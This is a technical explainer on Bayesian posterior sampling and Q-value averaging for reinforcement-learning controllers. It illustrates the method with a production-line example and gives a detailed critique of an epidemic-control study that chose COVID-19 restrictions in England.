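# Averaging Q-values over posterior parameter draws in reinforcement-learning control

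## The problem and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Engineers use it to build controllers, which are programs that observe a system, such as a robot arm, a pump or an epidemic, and repeatedly choose how to act on it. Trial and error on the real system is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so engineers usually train the controller in a simulator. The simulator has parameters, such as a friction coefficient or an infection rate, that its builder knows only roughly from limited data.

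The simplest approach is to fit one best estimate of the parameters and train on it as if it were true. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the resulting policy can vary from one sample to another. Their test system is a chain of eight steps. At each step the controller picks one of two actions, which succeed with probability 0.52 and 0.48. A failure ends the attempt, and only success at the last step earns a reward. They sampled each action 40 times at each step, built an estimated model from the counts and computed the best policy for that model. Repeating this 500 times with fresh samples produced 168 different policies out of a possible 256. With only 40 samples per action, the worse action has the higher estimated success rate about one time in three, and the computed policy then chooses it. One wrong choice lowers the chance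 of finishing the chain by about 8 per cent, and eight wrong choices nearly halve it.

Training can produce a different controller even when the estimate stays the same. It uses random numbers for starting values and exploratory actions, so a new random seed (the number that fixes their sequence) may be enough to change the result. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several robot policies trained to insert a peg into a hole, identically except for the seed. Some learned to drop the peg above the hole and grasp it again, which worked in the simulator but was prone to failure on the real robot.

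One remedy is to train under many plausible parameter sets and average what the controller learns from each. Averaging makes decisions more repeatable but doesn't guarantee they are right, because a controller can make the same wrong choice in every run.

### States, actions and Q-values

A machine on a production line is an example small enough to solve by hand. Its state, the information the controller uses to choose an action, is either sound or worn. The actions are the choices available to the controller, which can run a sound machine fast or slow but can only repair a worn one. Each action brings a reward, a number for how good the immediate result is. The reward is 10 for running fast, 8 for running slow, and −2 for a repair, which makes the machine sound again. Running slow never causes wear. Running fast wears the machine out with probability θ, the only parameter not known exactly.

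The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, here 0.8, once for every step of delay. A reward one step away counts at 80 per cent, and a reward two steps away at 64 per cent. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Under the policy "always run slow", the return for a sound machine is 8 + 6.4 + 5.12 + … = 40, and the return for a worn machine is −2 + 0.8 × 40 = 30.

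The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following a given policy. The optimal Q-value is the Q-value under the best policy. If θ is 0.30, running slow is worth 40 and running fast is worth 10 + 0.8 × (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 30) = 39.6, so the controller should run slow. If θ is 0.20, running fast is worth 41.72 and running slow is worth 41.38, so it should run fast. The two actions are worth the same when θ is exactly 0.25.

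Q-learning estimates these numbers from experience, without anyone having to solve the equations. It keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After each step, in which action a in state s brought reward r and led to state s′, it corrects one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the learning rate η sets the size of the correction. Suppose the table holds 40 for both fast and slow running and 30 for repair, and η is 0.1. A fast run that wears the machine out gives a target of 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 34, so the entry for fast drops to 39.4, below the entry for slow. A fast run without wear gives a target of 42, so the entry rises to 40.2, above the entry for slow. Despite such fluctuations, the table provably converges to the optimal Q-values if every state-action pair keeps coming up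 indefinitely and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). This guarantee no longer holds once a neural network replaces the table. It also applies only to the simulator, so a table that has converged for θ = 0.20 is still wrong for a machine whose true rate is 0.30.

### What the data leave open

Bayesian statistics represents uncertain knowledge of a parameter as a probability distribution. The prior is the distribution before observing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the parameter. Multiplying the two and rescaling the product to sum to one gives the posterior, which is the distribution after observing the data.

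Suppose the factory has a record of 20 fast runs, 4 of which ended in wear. A uniform prior treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, and the likelihood is proportional to θ⁴(1 − θ)¹⁶. The posterior is then a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 17 (one plus the number of wear events, one plus the number of runs without). Murphy works through the same kind of update for a slot machine with an unknown payout rate. The posterior has a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.09, and the probability that θ is above 0.25, where running slow is the better action, is 37 per cent. The single best estimate, 4 out of 20, doesn't include this uncertainty. Running fast is the better action under that estimate, but running slow would have been better if two more of the twenty runs had ended in wear.

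Uncertainty about θ differs from randomness in the machine. Even if the factory knew that θ was 0.20, it could not predict whether the next fast run would cause wear, and more data would not change that. Data do reduce the uncertainty about θ. A record of 200 runs with 40 wear events lowers the standard deviation to 0.03. Q-learning accounts for the machine's randomness, since a Q-value is an expectation over everything that may happen in the simulator, but it does not account for uncertainty about θ, because each simulator runs with one fixed value.

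A posterior over θ also represents only uncertainty about which parameter value is right within the model. The model is misspecified if no value of θ makes the simulator match the real system, which could happen if wear depends on temperature and the simulator ignores this. The posterior can then be narrow but concentrated on values of θ that predict the machine's behavior poorly.

### The method in three lines

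1. Draw K parameter sets θ₁, …, θ_K from the posterior.
2. For each k, learn a Q-function Q_k in a simulator that uses θ_k as if it were the truth.
3. In state s, choose the action a that maximises Q̄(s,a) = (1/K) Σ Q_k(s,a).

Each θ_k is a posterior draw, Q_k is the Q-function for that draw, and Q̄ ("Q-bar") is the average of the Q_k over the draws. Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025) use this scheme in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* to choose restrictions in a simulated replay of England's epidemic. The algorithm in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) also samples models from a posterior and averages their Q-values, but it evaluates one fixed policy in all of them, whereas each Q_k here assumes the best policy for its own draw. Averaging the Q_k amounts to assuming that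 the controller will learn the true θ right after its next action, an assumption known as QMDP.

For the sound machine, three draws might turn out as follows.

| Draw | θ | Q-value of running fast | Q-value of running slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 45.56 | 44.44 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 41.72 | 41.38 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 39.20 | 40.00 |
| Average | | 42.16 | 41.94 |

The controller runs the machine fast. The action gap is the difference between the averaged values of the best and second-best actions. Here it is 0.22, which is small compared with the spread between draws. If the last draw had been 0.45 instead of 0.35, the average for fast would have fallen to 41.89 and the controller would have run the machine slow, even though fast has the higher value in two draws out of three. About one draw in eighty is 0.45 or higher.

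More draws remove this kind of luck. As K grows, the action gap in the example settles near 0.14 in favour of running fast, and the procedure selects that action in practically every rerun. Now suppose the true rate is 0.30. A machine with that rate has 4 or fewer wear events in 20 runs about 24 per cent of the time, so the factory's record would not be unusual. Running slow would be the right action, but the averaged controller would still run fast in practically every rerun and lose about 4 per cent of the return. A larger K cannot correct a misleading record, because all the draws come from the posterior based on that record.

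### Four meanings of "stable"

Much of the confusion about what averaging achieves comes from the word "stable". Iannucci and colleagues apply it to the Q-table and to the actions the table induces, and they link both to consistent total rewards. *Dynamic Treatment on Networks* (2026), which also trains one network per posterior draw, reports that 10 to 20 draws "yield stable ensemble policies". The word is used for at least four properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

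In the narrowest sense, convergence means that the Q-table stops changing during training. A builder can check this by tracking the largest change in any entry from one training episode to the next. This check covers only a single run, and a shrinking learning rate can satisfy it too early. With a learning rate η of 0.001, an entry of 40 with an update target of 34 moves by only 0.006, however far it still is from its proper value.

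Another meaning is that reruns choose the same action. The agreement rate measures this as the share of decisions on which two independent runs of the whole procedure coincide. In *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) more strictly require that two runs on separately sampled data return the identical policy with high probability, though they let the runs share internal random numbers. Their experiments with Atari video games show that agreement is not enough. When they rounded the Q-values of neural networks onto a coarse grid, networks trained from different seeds chose the same action more often, but on the game Breakout they also scored poorly because they agreed on the wrong actions. The networks kept the extra agreement and matched the scores of the unmodified method only when training included regularisation, a penalty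 that discourages extreme values.

A third usage refers to returns that vary little between runs. Policies with similar returns can behave quite differently and so fail in different ways, as *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Policies with similar estimated values can also behave differently. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) retrained, from several random starts, a controller that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The runs gave similar Q-value estimates but recommended different doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Conversely, two copies of one policy can earn different returns on the production line because one machine wears out sooner. A handful of runs also gives a poor estimate of the spread. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning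 For Economics* (2026), comparisons based on five runs per game on one Atari benchmark showed an improvement from a meaningless change more than half the time.

Control engineers use "stability" in yet another sense, for a property of the controlled system. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) defines it, for a controller that reacts to the state it observes, as meaning that a system that starts near its target state stays near it or, in the stronger version, converges to it. This is called closed-loop stability. A controller can behave identically in every run and still lack it. If a system's deviation from the target grows by 20 per cent per step without control, and the controller always pushes back by 10 per cent of the current deviation, the deviation still grows by 10 per cent per step in every run.

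Maximising reward does not by default make the controlled system stable. As *Stabilization Learning* (2026) notes, stability typically takes extra assumptions, constraints or a check after training. *Reinforcement learning for constrained stochastic linear–quadratic control in continuous time* (2026) trained a controller from 20 different seeds and reported the spread of the two learned gains, the factors that turn the measured state into an action, separately from the stability of the controlled system. With the smallest amount of simulated data per round, all 20 runs completed training, and the gains were 0.81 ± 0.28 and 0.03 ± 0.06. A run passed the stability test if the system's average squared state would shrink over time under every controller recorded during training. Of the 20 runs, 19 passed for one gain and 18 for the other.

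## Drawing parameter sets from the posterior

### Why one best estimate is not enough

Suppose the number of patients in a hospital multiplies each day by a growth factor of either 1.0 or 1.2, and the data leave both equally likely. After ten days, 100 patients have become either 100 or 619, so the expected growth is 3.60-fold. A simulator that uses the mean factor, 1.1, predicts 2.59-fold growth. The expected growth is higher because growth compounds, so the high factor raises the final count above the simulator's prediction by more than the low factor lowers it. If the hospital has 400 beds, the simulator predicts that it will have enough, although it has an even chance of overflowing.

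The data also rule out the mean factor. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes the same problem in simulators learned from data. If a posterior has two separate peaks, its mean can fall between them, where the probability is low, and a policy trained at that mean performs worse as a result.

The effect of averaging over the posterior depends on the system. On the production line from the previous section, the gap between running fast and running slow is 0.15 at the posterior mean wear rate and 0.14 when averaged over the posterior, so a builder could use the mean and lose almost nothing. The difference between the two methods grows when the effects of one unknown parameter compound over time, as in an epidemic.

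Each draw also has to stay fixed for a whole simulated run. If the simulator picks 1.0 or 1.2 anew every day, high and low days offset each other and the expected growth falls back to 2.59-fold. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps one model for each simulated run, whereas many earlier methods switch models at every step. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an objective that redraws the model at every step. This objective matches the ordinary posterior average only if the model stays fixed for the episode or the posterior has shrunk to a single model.

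### Exact draws for small tables

In a simulator with a few states, the unknowns are the probabilities of each next state after each action. Suppose a fast run can leave the machine sound, worn or broken, and 20 recorded runs ended in these states 16, 3 and 1 times. With a uniform prior, the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Its parameters are the counts plus one, here 17, 4 and 2. To make a draw, a program samples three numbers from gamma distributions with these shape parameters and divides each by their sum. The draws are exact and independent, and they take little compute.

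The drawback is that every state-action pair has its own posterior, so a thousand fast runs don't improve the simulator's estimate of wear at medium speed. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* shows that, for a fixed policy, the value in the mean model equals the average value over the posterior if the pairs are independent and no state recurs within an episode. The hospital example violates the independence condition because one growth factor governs all ten days. In most physical and epidemic simulators, too, a few parameters affect all states and actions, and the posterior has no closed form.

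### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces draws from any posterior that a program can evaluate up to a constant. It starts at some parameter value and proposes a nearby one. It computes prior times likelihood at both values and accepts the move with probability equal to the new product divided by the old, or always if that ratio is above one. For the factory's record of 4 wear events in 20 runs, a proposed move from θ = 0.20 to θ = 0.30 has a ratio of 0.60, so the chain accepts it 60 per cent of the time. It always accepts the reverse move. In the long run the chain spends time at each value in proportion to its posterior probability.

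Successive values in an MCMC chain resemble each other, so 25 draws should come from points far apart in a long chain, after its beginning has been discarded. The chain can also get stuck around one peak of the posterior. Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, call this a common problem with MCMC alone and instead spread a population of samples over the posterior.

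MCMC suits a controller trained once on a fixed record, but it is awkward for one that must re-plan as data arrive, because each new observation changes the posterior and the chain has to run again on the whole record. Hidden states add more computation. If the number of infected people isn't observed, the likelihood has to account for every possible history of infections, and particle MCMC estimates it by simulation at each step of the chain. Temfack and Wyse (2025), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Squared for Online Inference in Stochastic Epidemic Models*, consider particle MCMC too slow for real-time use.

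### SMC² step by step

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of weighted guesses, called particles, and updates the weights as each observation arrives. *SMC^2* (Chopin, Jacob and Papaspiliopoulos, 2011) nests one such population inside another to estimate fixed parameters and a changing hidden state together. Iannucci and colleagues use this algorithm to draw parameter sets for their epidemic controller. Their model divides the population into 14 groups, such as susceptible, infectious and vaccinated, but the only data are daily counts of occupied intensive-care beds.

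1. Draw many parameter sets from the prior. These are the outer particles, and each starts with equal weight. Give each one its own cloud of inner particles, where an inner particle is a complete guess at the hidden state.
2. When a new bed count arrives, simulate every inner particle forward by one day under its own parameter set. Weight it by the probability of the observed count given that state.
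3. Average these inner weights within each cloud. The average estimates how probable the new count was under that parameter set, so multiply the outer particle's weight by it. Within each cloud, copy the inner particles that predicted well and drop those that predicted badly.
4. Compute the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the outer weights divided by the sum of their squares. If it falls below a threshold, commonly half the number of outer particles, resample: copy outer particles, each with its cloud, in proportion to their weights, and reset the weights to equal.
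5. Move the copies apart. For each one, propose a new parameter set, run a fresh cloud through the data and accept or reject the proposal by the MCMC rule.

In an example with four outer particles, the first count has estimated probabilities of 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02 under them. Their shares of the weight are then 50, 25, 12.5 and 12.5 per cent, and the effective sample size is 2.9. The next count has probabilities of 0.10, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, which raises the first particle's share to 85 per cent and lowers the effective sample size to 1.4. The algorithm resamples because this is below two, half the number of particles, and three or four of the new particles are copies of the first. Without the move step, the population would now consist almost entirely of one parameter set.

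The estimate in step 3 is noisy but correct on average. Chopin and colleagues prove that, as a result, the outer particles target the exact posterior for any number of inner particles. In practice, however, *Towards automatic calibration of the number of state particles* (2015) notes that too few inner particles degrade the results and too many waste computing time. Chopin and colleagues start with a small number and suggest increasing it, for example by doubling, whenever the acceptance rate in step 5 falls too low.

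Step 5 takes the most computation because it replays the whole record for every proposal. Temfack and Wyse replay only a recent window. With 1,000 outer particles, 500 inner particles and an 80-day window, they processed a year of Irish COVID-19 data in under five hours on a desktop computer. The window makes the method approximate rather than exact, but in their simulated epidemics the estimates stayed close to those of the full algorithm. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* (2025) reduces computation instead by replacing the inner particle clouds with a Kalman filter that assumes Gaussian distributions.

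### Why parameters and hidden state belong together

Each simulated training run needs a starting state as well as parameters, and the builder has to draw the two as a pair. Suppose the data show 100 new infections a day. A transmission rate of 0.2 with 500 infectious people fits this, and so does a rate of 0.4 with 250. If the builder draws rates and states separately, half of the combinations are wrong, because 0.2 with 250 people gives 50 infections a day and 0.4 with 500 gives 200. The controller would be trained on epidemics that contradict the data.

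SMC² makes it easy to draw parameters and states in pairs because each parameter set has its own cloud of states. The program picks a parameter set (an outer particle) with probability proportional to its weight, then picks a state (an inner particle) from that set's cloud in the same way. Ignoring the weights would give draws from an earlier posterior, not the current one. Iannucci and colleagues run SMC² with 500 particles and pass 25 pairs to Q-learning every ten days, at each decision.

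Early in an epidemic, any algorithm has little data to learn from. Temfack and Wyse computed a posterior for a simulated 100-day outbreak, and it stayed wide for about the first 20 days and narrowed towards the peak. Iannucci and colleagues avoid this period by starting their controller in August 2020 with a posterior from the preceding months, because they expected early decisions based on a uniform prior to be unreliable. Their results therefore don't show how well the averaged controller would perform in the first weeks of an outbreak.

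### Ensembles of learned models

All of these methods require a simulator with a modest number of unknown parameters. Often engineers have only a record of past operation, so they train a neural network on it to predict the next state. The network's weights are then the parameters, and there are far too many for exact Bayesian inference. Instead, engineers usually train an ensemble of networks on the same data from different random starting values and treat each network as one posterior draw.

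The networks in an ensemble should give similar estimates where the data determine the answer and different ones where they don't. Ni and colleagues demonstrate this on a choice between two slot machines, using data from only the first. After training, the networks' estimates of the first machine's payout were nearly identical, and the spread of their estimates for the second was about ten times larger. A posterior should behave this way, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that the spread is the right size.

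Evidence on how many networks to use is mixed. Ni and colleagues trained controllers on D4RL, a collection of recorded data from simulated robots. On its 12 walking and running tasks, the average score was 80.1 with 100 networks, 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with 5. They had tuned the other settings for 100 networks, which may have put the smaller ensembles at a disadvantage. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports no appreciable improvement beyond 10 networks on exploration problems, where the task was to choose informative experiments. Ni and colleagues simulate much further ahead, often for hundreds of steps, so small differences between networks have more time to grow.

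Their controller came close to the best competing method on the 12 walking and running tasks, scoring 80.1 against 83.6, but did much worse on six tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. There it scored 28.8, against 64.9 for the best competitor that also used a learned model. The maze data cover few of the possible routes, and the robot's contacts with the ground and walls are hard to predict. An ensemble isn't a useful posterior when every network in it is poor.

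Two methods from 2026 reweight the networks. Lin, Zhang and colleagues give a network more weight the better its predictions fit the controller's current Q-values, so a network can gain weight without fitting the recorded data any better than the others. Lin, Wang and Zheng keep only the networks that predict the lowest values and favour the lowest of these, to make the controller cautious. Both methods perform well on benchmarks, but neither produces the posterior draws that Q̄ requires.

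### How draws mislead

If a modeller fixes a parameter by hand, it has the same value in every draw, so the draws don't represent any uncertainty about it. Iannucci and colleagues fix the average incubation and infectious periods at 9.86 and 10.41 days after tuning them to the data, and take the rates of admission to and discharge from intensive care from the literature. They treat only four transmission rates, one for each level of restrictions, as uncertain.

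Fixing a parameter at one value can change the decision. In a simple epidemic model without an incubation stage, early growth equals the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Growth of 0.10 a day is equally consistent with a transmission rate of 0.20 and a recovery rate of 0.10, or with rates of 0.30 and 0.20. A restriction that cuts transmission by 40 per cent lowers the two transmission rates to 0.12 and 0.18, so the epidemic keeps growing in the first case and shrinks in the second. A builder who fixes the recovery rate at 0.10 will never see the second case. The fit to past data doesn't reveal this problem, and the builder can detect it only by repeating the analysis with another plausible fixed value and finding that the chosen action changes.

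Duplicate particles are easier to detect. Resampling fills the population with copies, which remain if the move step rejects most proposals. If 25 draws contain six distinct parameter sets, the Q-values are averaged over only six simulators. The effective sample size can't be used to detect this just after resampling, because all the weights are equal then and it is at its maximum. The builder should count the distinct parameter sets among the draws and check the acceptance rate of the moves. An MCMC chain that rejects most proposals also repeats parameter sets.

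A posterior can also be too narrow. If the factory's log lists each of its 20 runs ten times, the posterior becomes as narrow as one from 200 runs, even though the copies add no information. Daily bed counts can have a similar effect, because many patients stay for days and successive counts are far from independent. The width also depends on the assumed measurement noise. Iannucci and colleagues fix the noise setting by hand, and at their value, counts around 1,000 beds would scatter by about 320. A setting ten times higher would reduce this to about 105 and make the posterior narrower.

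Ensembles can be badly overconfident. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published ensemble of five networks that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. The networks tended to disagree more where the ensemble's errors were larger, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 simulated steps. But their spread was far too small. Only 4.6 per cent of the true values lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, when about 68 per cent should have. One cause is that the five networks share most of their layers, which limits how much they can differ. Another is that the software feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to every network at each step, which stops their differences from accumulating, much as daily redrawing does in the hospital example. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33 per cent. These numbers come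 from one robot and one dataset, and Singh trained no controller, so the effect of this overconfidence on decisions is unknown.

When the posterior is overconfident, the parameter draws barely differ, so their Q-functions barely differ too. Reruns of the averaged controller then agree even with few draws, which is easy to mistake for success.

The last fault is misspecification. Its signs include errors that keep the same direction for many days and estimates that keep drifting although the real quantity should be constant. In the Irish data, Temfack and Wyse found that their model missed a sudden drop in reported cases in January 2021. They suggest that the model changes too smoothly, or that testing or reporting changed. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) notes that different models fit different phases of an epidemic best, even if the disease has not changed.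 It runs SMC² on several models and weights them by how well they predict the data. A builder can extend this to control by drawing a model and then its parameters, though this helps only if one of the models is roughly right.

Misspecification is worse for control than for forecasting. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, policy optimization searches for the actions with the highest predicted return, so it tends to find the places where the simulator overestimates the return.

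### A posterior predictive check

A posterior predictive check compares data simulated from the draws with real data, and it works best on data not used in fitting. The builder sets aside the last stretch of the record and computes the posterior from the rest. For each draw, the builder then simulates the held-out stretch from that draw's hidden state, using the actions people actually took and adding measurement noise. The real data should fall inside the simulated 95 per cent range about 95 per cent of the time.

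The factory can run this check on its next 20 fast runs. For each draw of θ, it simulates 20 runs and counts the wear events. Across many draws, 95 per cent of the counts lie between 1 and 10. With θ fixed at the best estimate of 0.20, the range is 1 to 7. A real count of 9 would therefore fall outside the range for the single estimate but inside the range for the posterior. If the real count falls outside both ranges, as 12 would, the factory should suspect the model or its data before it draws more parameter sets.

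A model can match the total count and still be wrong. Suppose 5 of the 20 runs cause wear, close to the expected 4.5, but they are the five hottest runs. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the five runs with wear would be the five hottest is about 1 in 15,500. The check therefore has to include whatever the simulator leaves out and whatever the controller's reward depends on, such as the height of a peak or the number of days above capacity.

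Temfack and Wyse ran a check of this kind on Irish case numbers. They withheld 21 days of data, and the observed counts fell within the forecast's 95 per cent range. This is some evidence against overconfidence over three weeks, but a range that was much too wide would also have passed. Iannucci and colleagues simulated the restrictions that the government imposed over 300 days, and the average simulated bed count closely followed the real one. This test was easier because they had fitted the posterior to the same 300 days, and the average doesn't show whether the spread of the draws is right.

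Even a well-designed check covers only actions that someone has tried. If the factory has never run the machine at medium speed, no held-out data can show whether the simulator predicts wear correctly at that speed. The builder can restrict the controller to speeds the factory has already used, or collect some medium-speed runs before trusting the simulator there.

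## Training one value table per draw and averaging them

The next step after drawing the parameter sets is to train a Q-function in each resulting simulator and average the Q-functions. Iannucci and colleagues applied this full procedure to the problem of choosing COVID-19 restrictions in England over the 300 days from August 2020. Every ten days, their controller takes the latest count of occupied intensive-care beds, updates the posterior, trains 25 Q-tables, averages them and applies the best action for the next ten days. The controller did well in their tests, but the tests don't show how much averaging contributed.

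### The simulated epidemic

The simulator sorts the population into 14 groups and moves people between them in daily steps. Unvaccinated people can be susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, in intensive care or recovered. Vaccinated people have five groups for different levels of immunity, plus their own versions of the last four unvaccinated groups. Daily vaccination numbers come from health-service records. Each day, a susceptible person becomes infected with probability 1 − exp(−βI/N), where I is the number of infectious people, N is the population and β is the transmission rate. With β = 0.2 and 10,000 infectious people in a population of 56 million, almost all of them susceptible, this gives about 2,000 new infections a day.

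The controller chooses among four levels of restriction: none, mild closures such as a limit of six people at gatherings, a semi-lockdown with working from home, and a full lockdown. Each level has its own transmission rate, and stricter levels have lower rates. A posterior draw consists of these four rates and a matching number of people in each of the 14 groups.

All other parameters are the same in every draw, and one of them, the intensive care admission rate, looks too high. An infectious, unvaccinated person has a 9.5 per cent chance per day of entering intensive care and a 9.2 per cent chance of recovering, so about half of these people end up in intensive care. The real share was far smaller. In this model, a wave with 30,000 admissions takes only about 60,000 infections, or 0.1 per cent of England's population. The simulator can still match the bed counts because the transmission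 rates adjust to fit their growth. But with so few infections, the population gains almost no immunity, and a wave that would slow down by itself in reality keeps growing in the simulator. Averaging can't correct this, since every draw has the same admission rate.

### The reward

The cost of each day is one point per occupied bed plus a charge for restrictions. The charge depends on ℓ, the number of consecutive days on which restrictions have been at least as strict as they are now. The charge is zero without restrictions, 50 ln(1 + ℓ) for mild closures, 200ℓ for a semi-lockdown and 800ℓ for a full lockdown. Iannucci and colleagues multiplied it by a cost weight, testing values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Ten-day periods have the following costs at the lowest and highest weights.

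| Restriction level | Days 1–10, weight 0.2 | Days 11–20, weight 0.2 | Days 1–10, weight 0.8 | Days 11–20, weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild closures | 175 | 279 | 700 | 1,115 |
| Semi-lockdown | 2,200 | 6,200 | 8,800 | 24,800 |
| Full lockdown | 8,800 | 24,800 | 35,200 | 99,200 |

At a weight of 0.2, the first ten days of full lockdown carry the same penalty as 880 occupied beds on each of those days. At 0.8, the equivalent is 3,520 beds. The day count restarts once restrictions ease, so two ten-day lockdowns with a break between them are penalised about half as much as one twenty-day lockdown. The reward therefore favours short, repeated lockdowns, whether or not a government would prefer them. Iannucci and colleagues call the penalties illustrative and expect users to replace them.

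A day on which the bed count exceeds a crash limit incurs a fixed penalty instead. The paper gives two versions of this rule. The reward definition uses a limit of 6,000 beds and a penalty of 100,000, while the experimental settings use 5,000 beds and one million. At a weight of 0.8, a ten-day lockdown that might prevent one crash day is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that day by about 35 percentage points under the smaller penalty, but by only 3.5 points under the larger one. Anyone reproducing the results has to look for the actual values in the public code from Iannucci and colleagues.

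### The algorithm line by line

1. Read the current bed count and find its bin. The 200 bins cover 1 to 6,000 beds, and each is about 4.5 per cent wider than the one below, so a bin near 1,000 beds is about 45 beds wide.
2. Draw one set of four transmission rates, with its matching hidden state, from the current posterior, which SMC² supplies.
3. Set up a Q-table with 200 rows and four columns. Every draw begins with the same starting table, which comes from running Q-learning over the real record up to the first decision.
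4. Put the simulator into the drawn state and choose a restriction level. Usually this is the level with the highest entry in the current row, but sometimes it is a random one. The share of random choices falls from 20 to 5 per cent during training.
5. Simulate ten days at that level and add up the ten daily rewards to get R.
6. Find the new bin and correct the entry for the old bin and the chosen level by the usual Q-learning rule, with R as the reward and a discount factor of 0.95 per ten-day period.

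7. Choose a level for the new bin and continue until the simulator has run for ten such periods, or 100 days. This is one episode.
8. Return the simulator to the drawn state, keep the table and run the next episode, up to 80,000 episodes.
9. Do the same for all 25 draws and average the 25 tables entry by entry.
10. In the averaged table, find the row for the current bed count and apply its best level for the next ten days.
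11. Collect the ten new bed counts, update the posterior and start again. After 30 decisions, the 300 days are over.

Suppose the cost weight is 0.2 and the simulator spends its first ten days in full lockdown, with 1,500 beds occupied on average. The beds add 15,000 to the cost and the lockdown adds 8,800, so R is −23,800. If the best entry in the new row is −200,000, the target is −23,800 − 190,000 = −213,800. With a learning rate of 0.1, an old entry of −220,000 then rises to −219,380.

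The decision uses only one row of the averaged table, and the controller trains new tables ten days later. Iannucci and colleagues call the resulting actions Bayes-optimal, which is inaccurate because the average is computed as if the uncertainty will disappear after the next action.

### Why the controller needs simulated practice

Each table receives 800,000 updates, or 1,000 per entry on average, so the 25 tables together receive 20 million for every decision. These updates are spread unevenly because every episode starts from the same state and rarely reaches bins far from the current bed count. The lowest bins are narrower than one bed, so about 50 of the 200 bins contain no whole number and are never visited. An entry without updates keeps its starting value in all 25 tables, so its average reflects the starting table instead of the posterior.

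Iannucci and colleagues first tried ordinary Q-learning without a simulator. This baseline chooses a restriction level, applies it for ten days, adds up the rewards and makes one update. Over 300 days it makes 30 updates, so at least 770 of the 800 entries never change. Visiting every entry once would take 8,000 days, or almost 22 years. In tests on simulated epidemics, the baseline reacted late and weakly. Its average bed count rose above England's recorded peak and fell slowly, and its total reward was lower than that of the government's actions.

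The baseline shows why a controller must be trained in a simulator when it can make only 30 real decisions. It is not evidence that averaging helps, because a single table trained on one posterior draw would also have received 800,000 updates.

### Results against a threshold rule

The main comparison is with a simpler controller that sets the restriction level by three thresholds on the bed count, with no restrictions below the lowest and a full lockdown above the highest. To choose the thresholds, Iannucci and colleagues simulated 100 days for each candidate triple under 25 posterior draws and averaged the total reward. They searched the whole grid of triples at the first decision and only the neighbourhood of the previous best triple after that. The paper reports 2,300 triples from a grid of 30 points, but 30 points give 4,060 ordered triples, and 2,300 is the number for 25 points. In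 the text, the search minimises the average total reward, while in the pseudocode it maximises it. Only maximising makes sense, because the rewards are negative.

Each controller ran on ten simulated epidemics for each cost weight. At a weight of 0.2, both controllers kept fewer beds occupied than England actually had, and they earned nearly equal rewards, higher than the government's actions would have earned. At 0.5 and 0.8, both avoided strict restrictions and allowed more occupied beds. The Q-learning controller earned a higher reward than the threshold rule at these weights, and its total reward varied less across the ten epidemics. A policy that chose levels at random did badly.

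Iannucci and colleagues attribute the controllers' gains over the government to timing, since the controllers imposed restrictions slightly earlier and also lifted strict ones earlier. They acknowledge that the controllers had an advantage because they maximised the reward used to score them. The government also had other goals and may have had reasons to change restrictions gradually, which the controllers did not have to do.

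### What the comparison leaves open about averaging

Iannucci and colleagues credit averaging for the consistency of the Q-learning controller, but the smaller spread must come at least partly from something else, because the threshold rule also averages over 25 draws from the same posterior. The threshold rule averages the reward of one fixed rule across draws, whereas Q-learning trains a separate table for each draw and averages the tables. Iannucci and colleagues name the local search as one possible cause, since it makes the threshold rule depend on the triple found at the first decision.

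The two controllers also discount the future differently. According to the formulas, the threshold rule multiplies rewards by 0.95 for every day of delay and Q-learning by 0.95 for every ten days. A bed saved 50 days from now keeps 8 per cent of its value under the threshold rule and 77 per cent under Q-learning. In this simulator, intensive care follows infection by about 15 days on average, so the benefits of a lockdown arrive late while its costs begin immediately. If the code follows the formulas, the threshold search undervalues early restrictions, and this alone could explain why it earned less reward.

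The threshold rule and Q-learning also differ in how often they can act. In the pseudocode, the threshold rule can change the restriction level every day as the bed count changes, but Q-learning has to keep its level for ten days. Frequent changes could help the threshold rule, because each easing restarts the day count in the reward, or hurt it, because it reacts to random fluctuations in the bed count.

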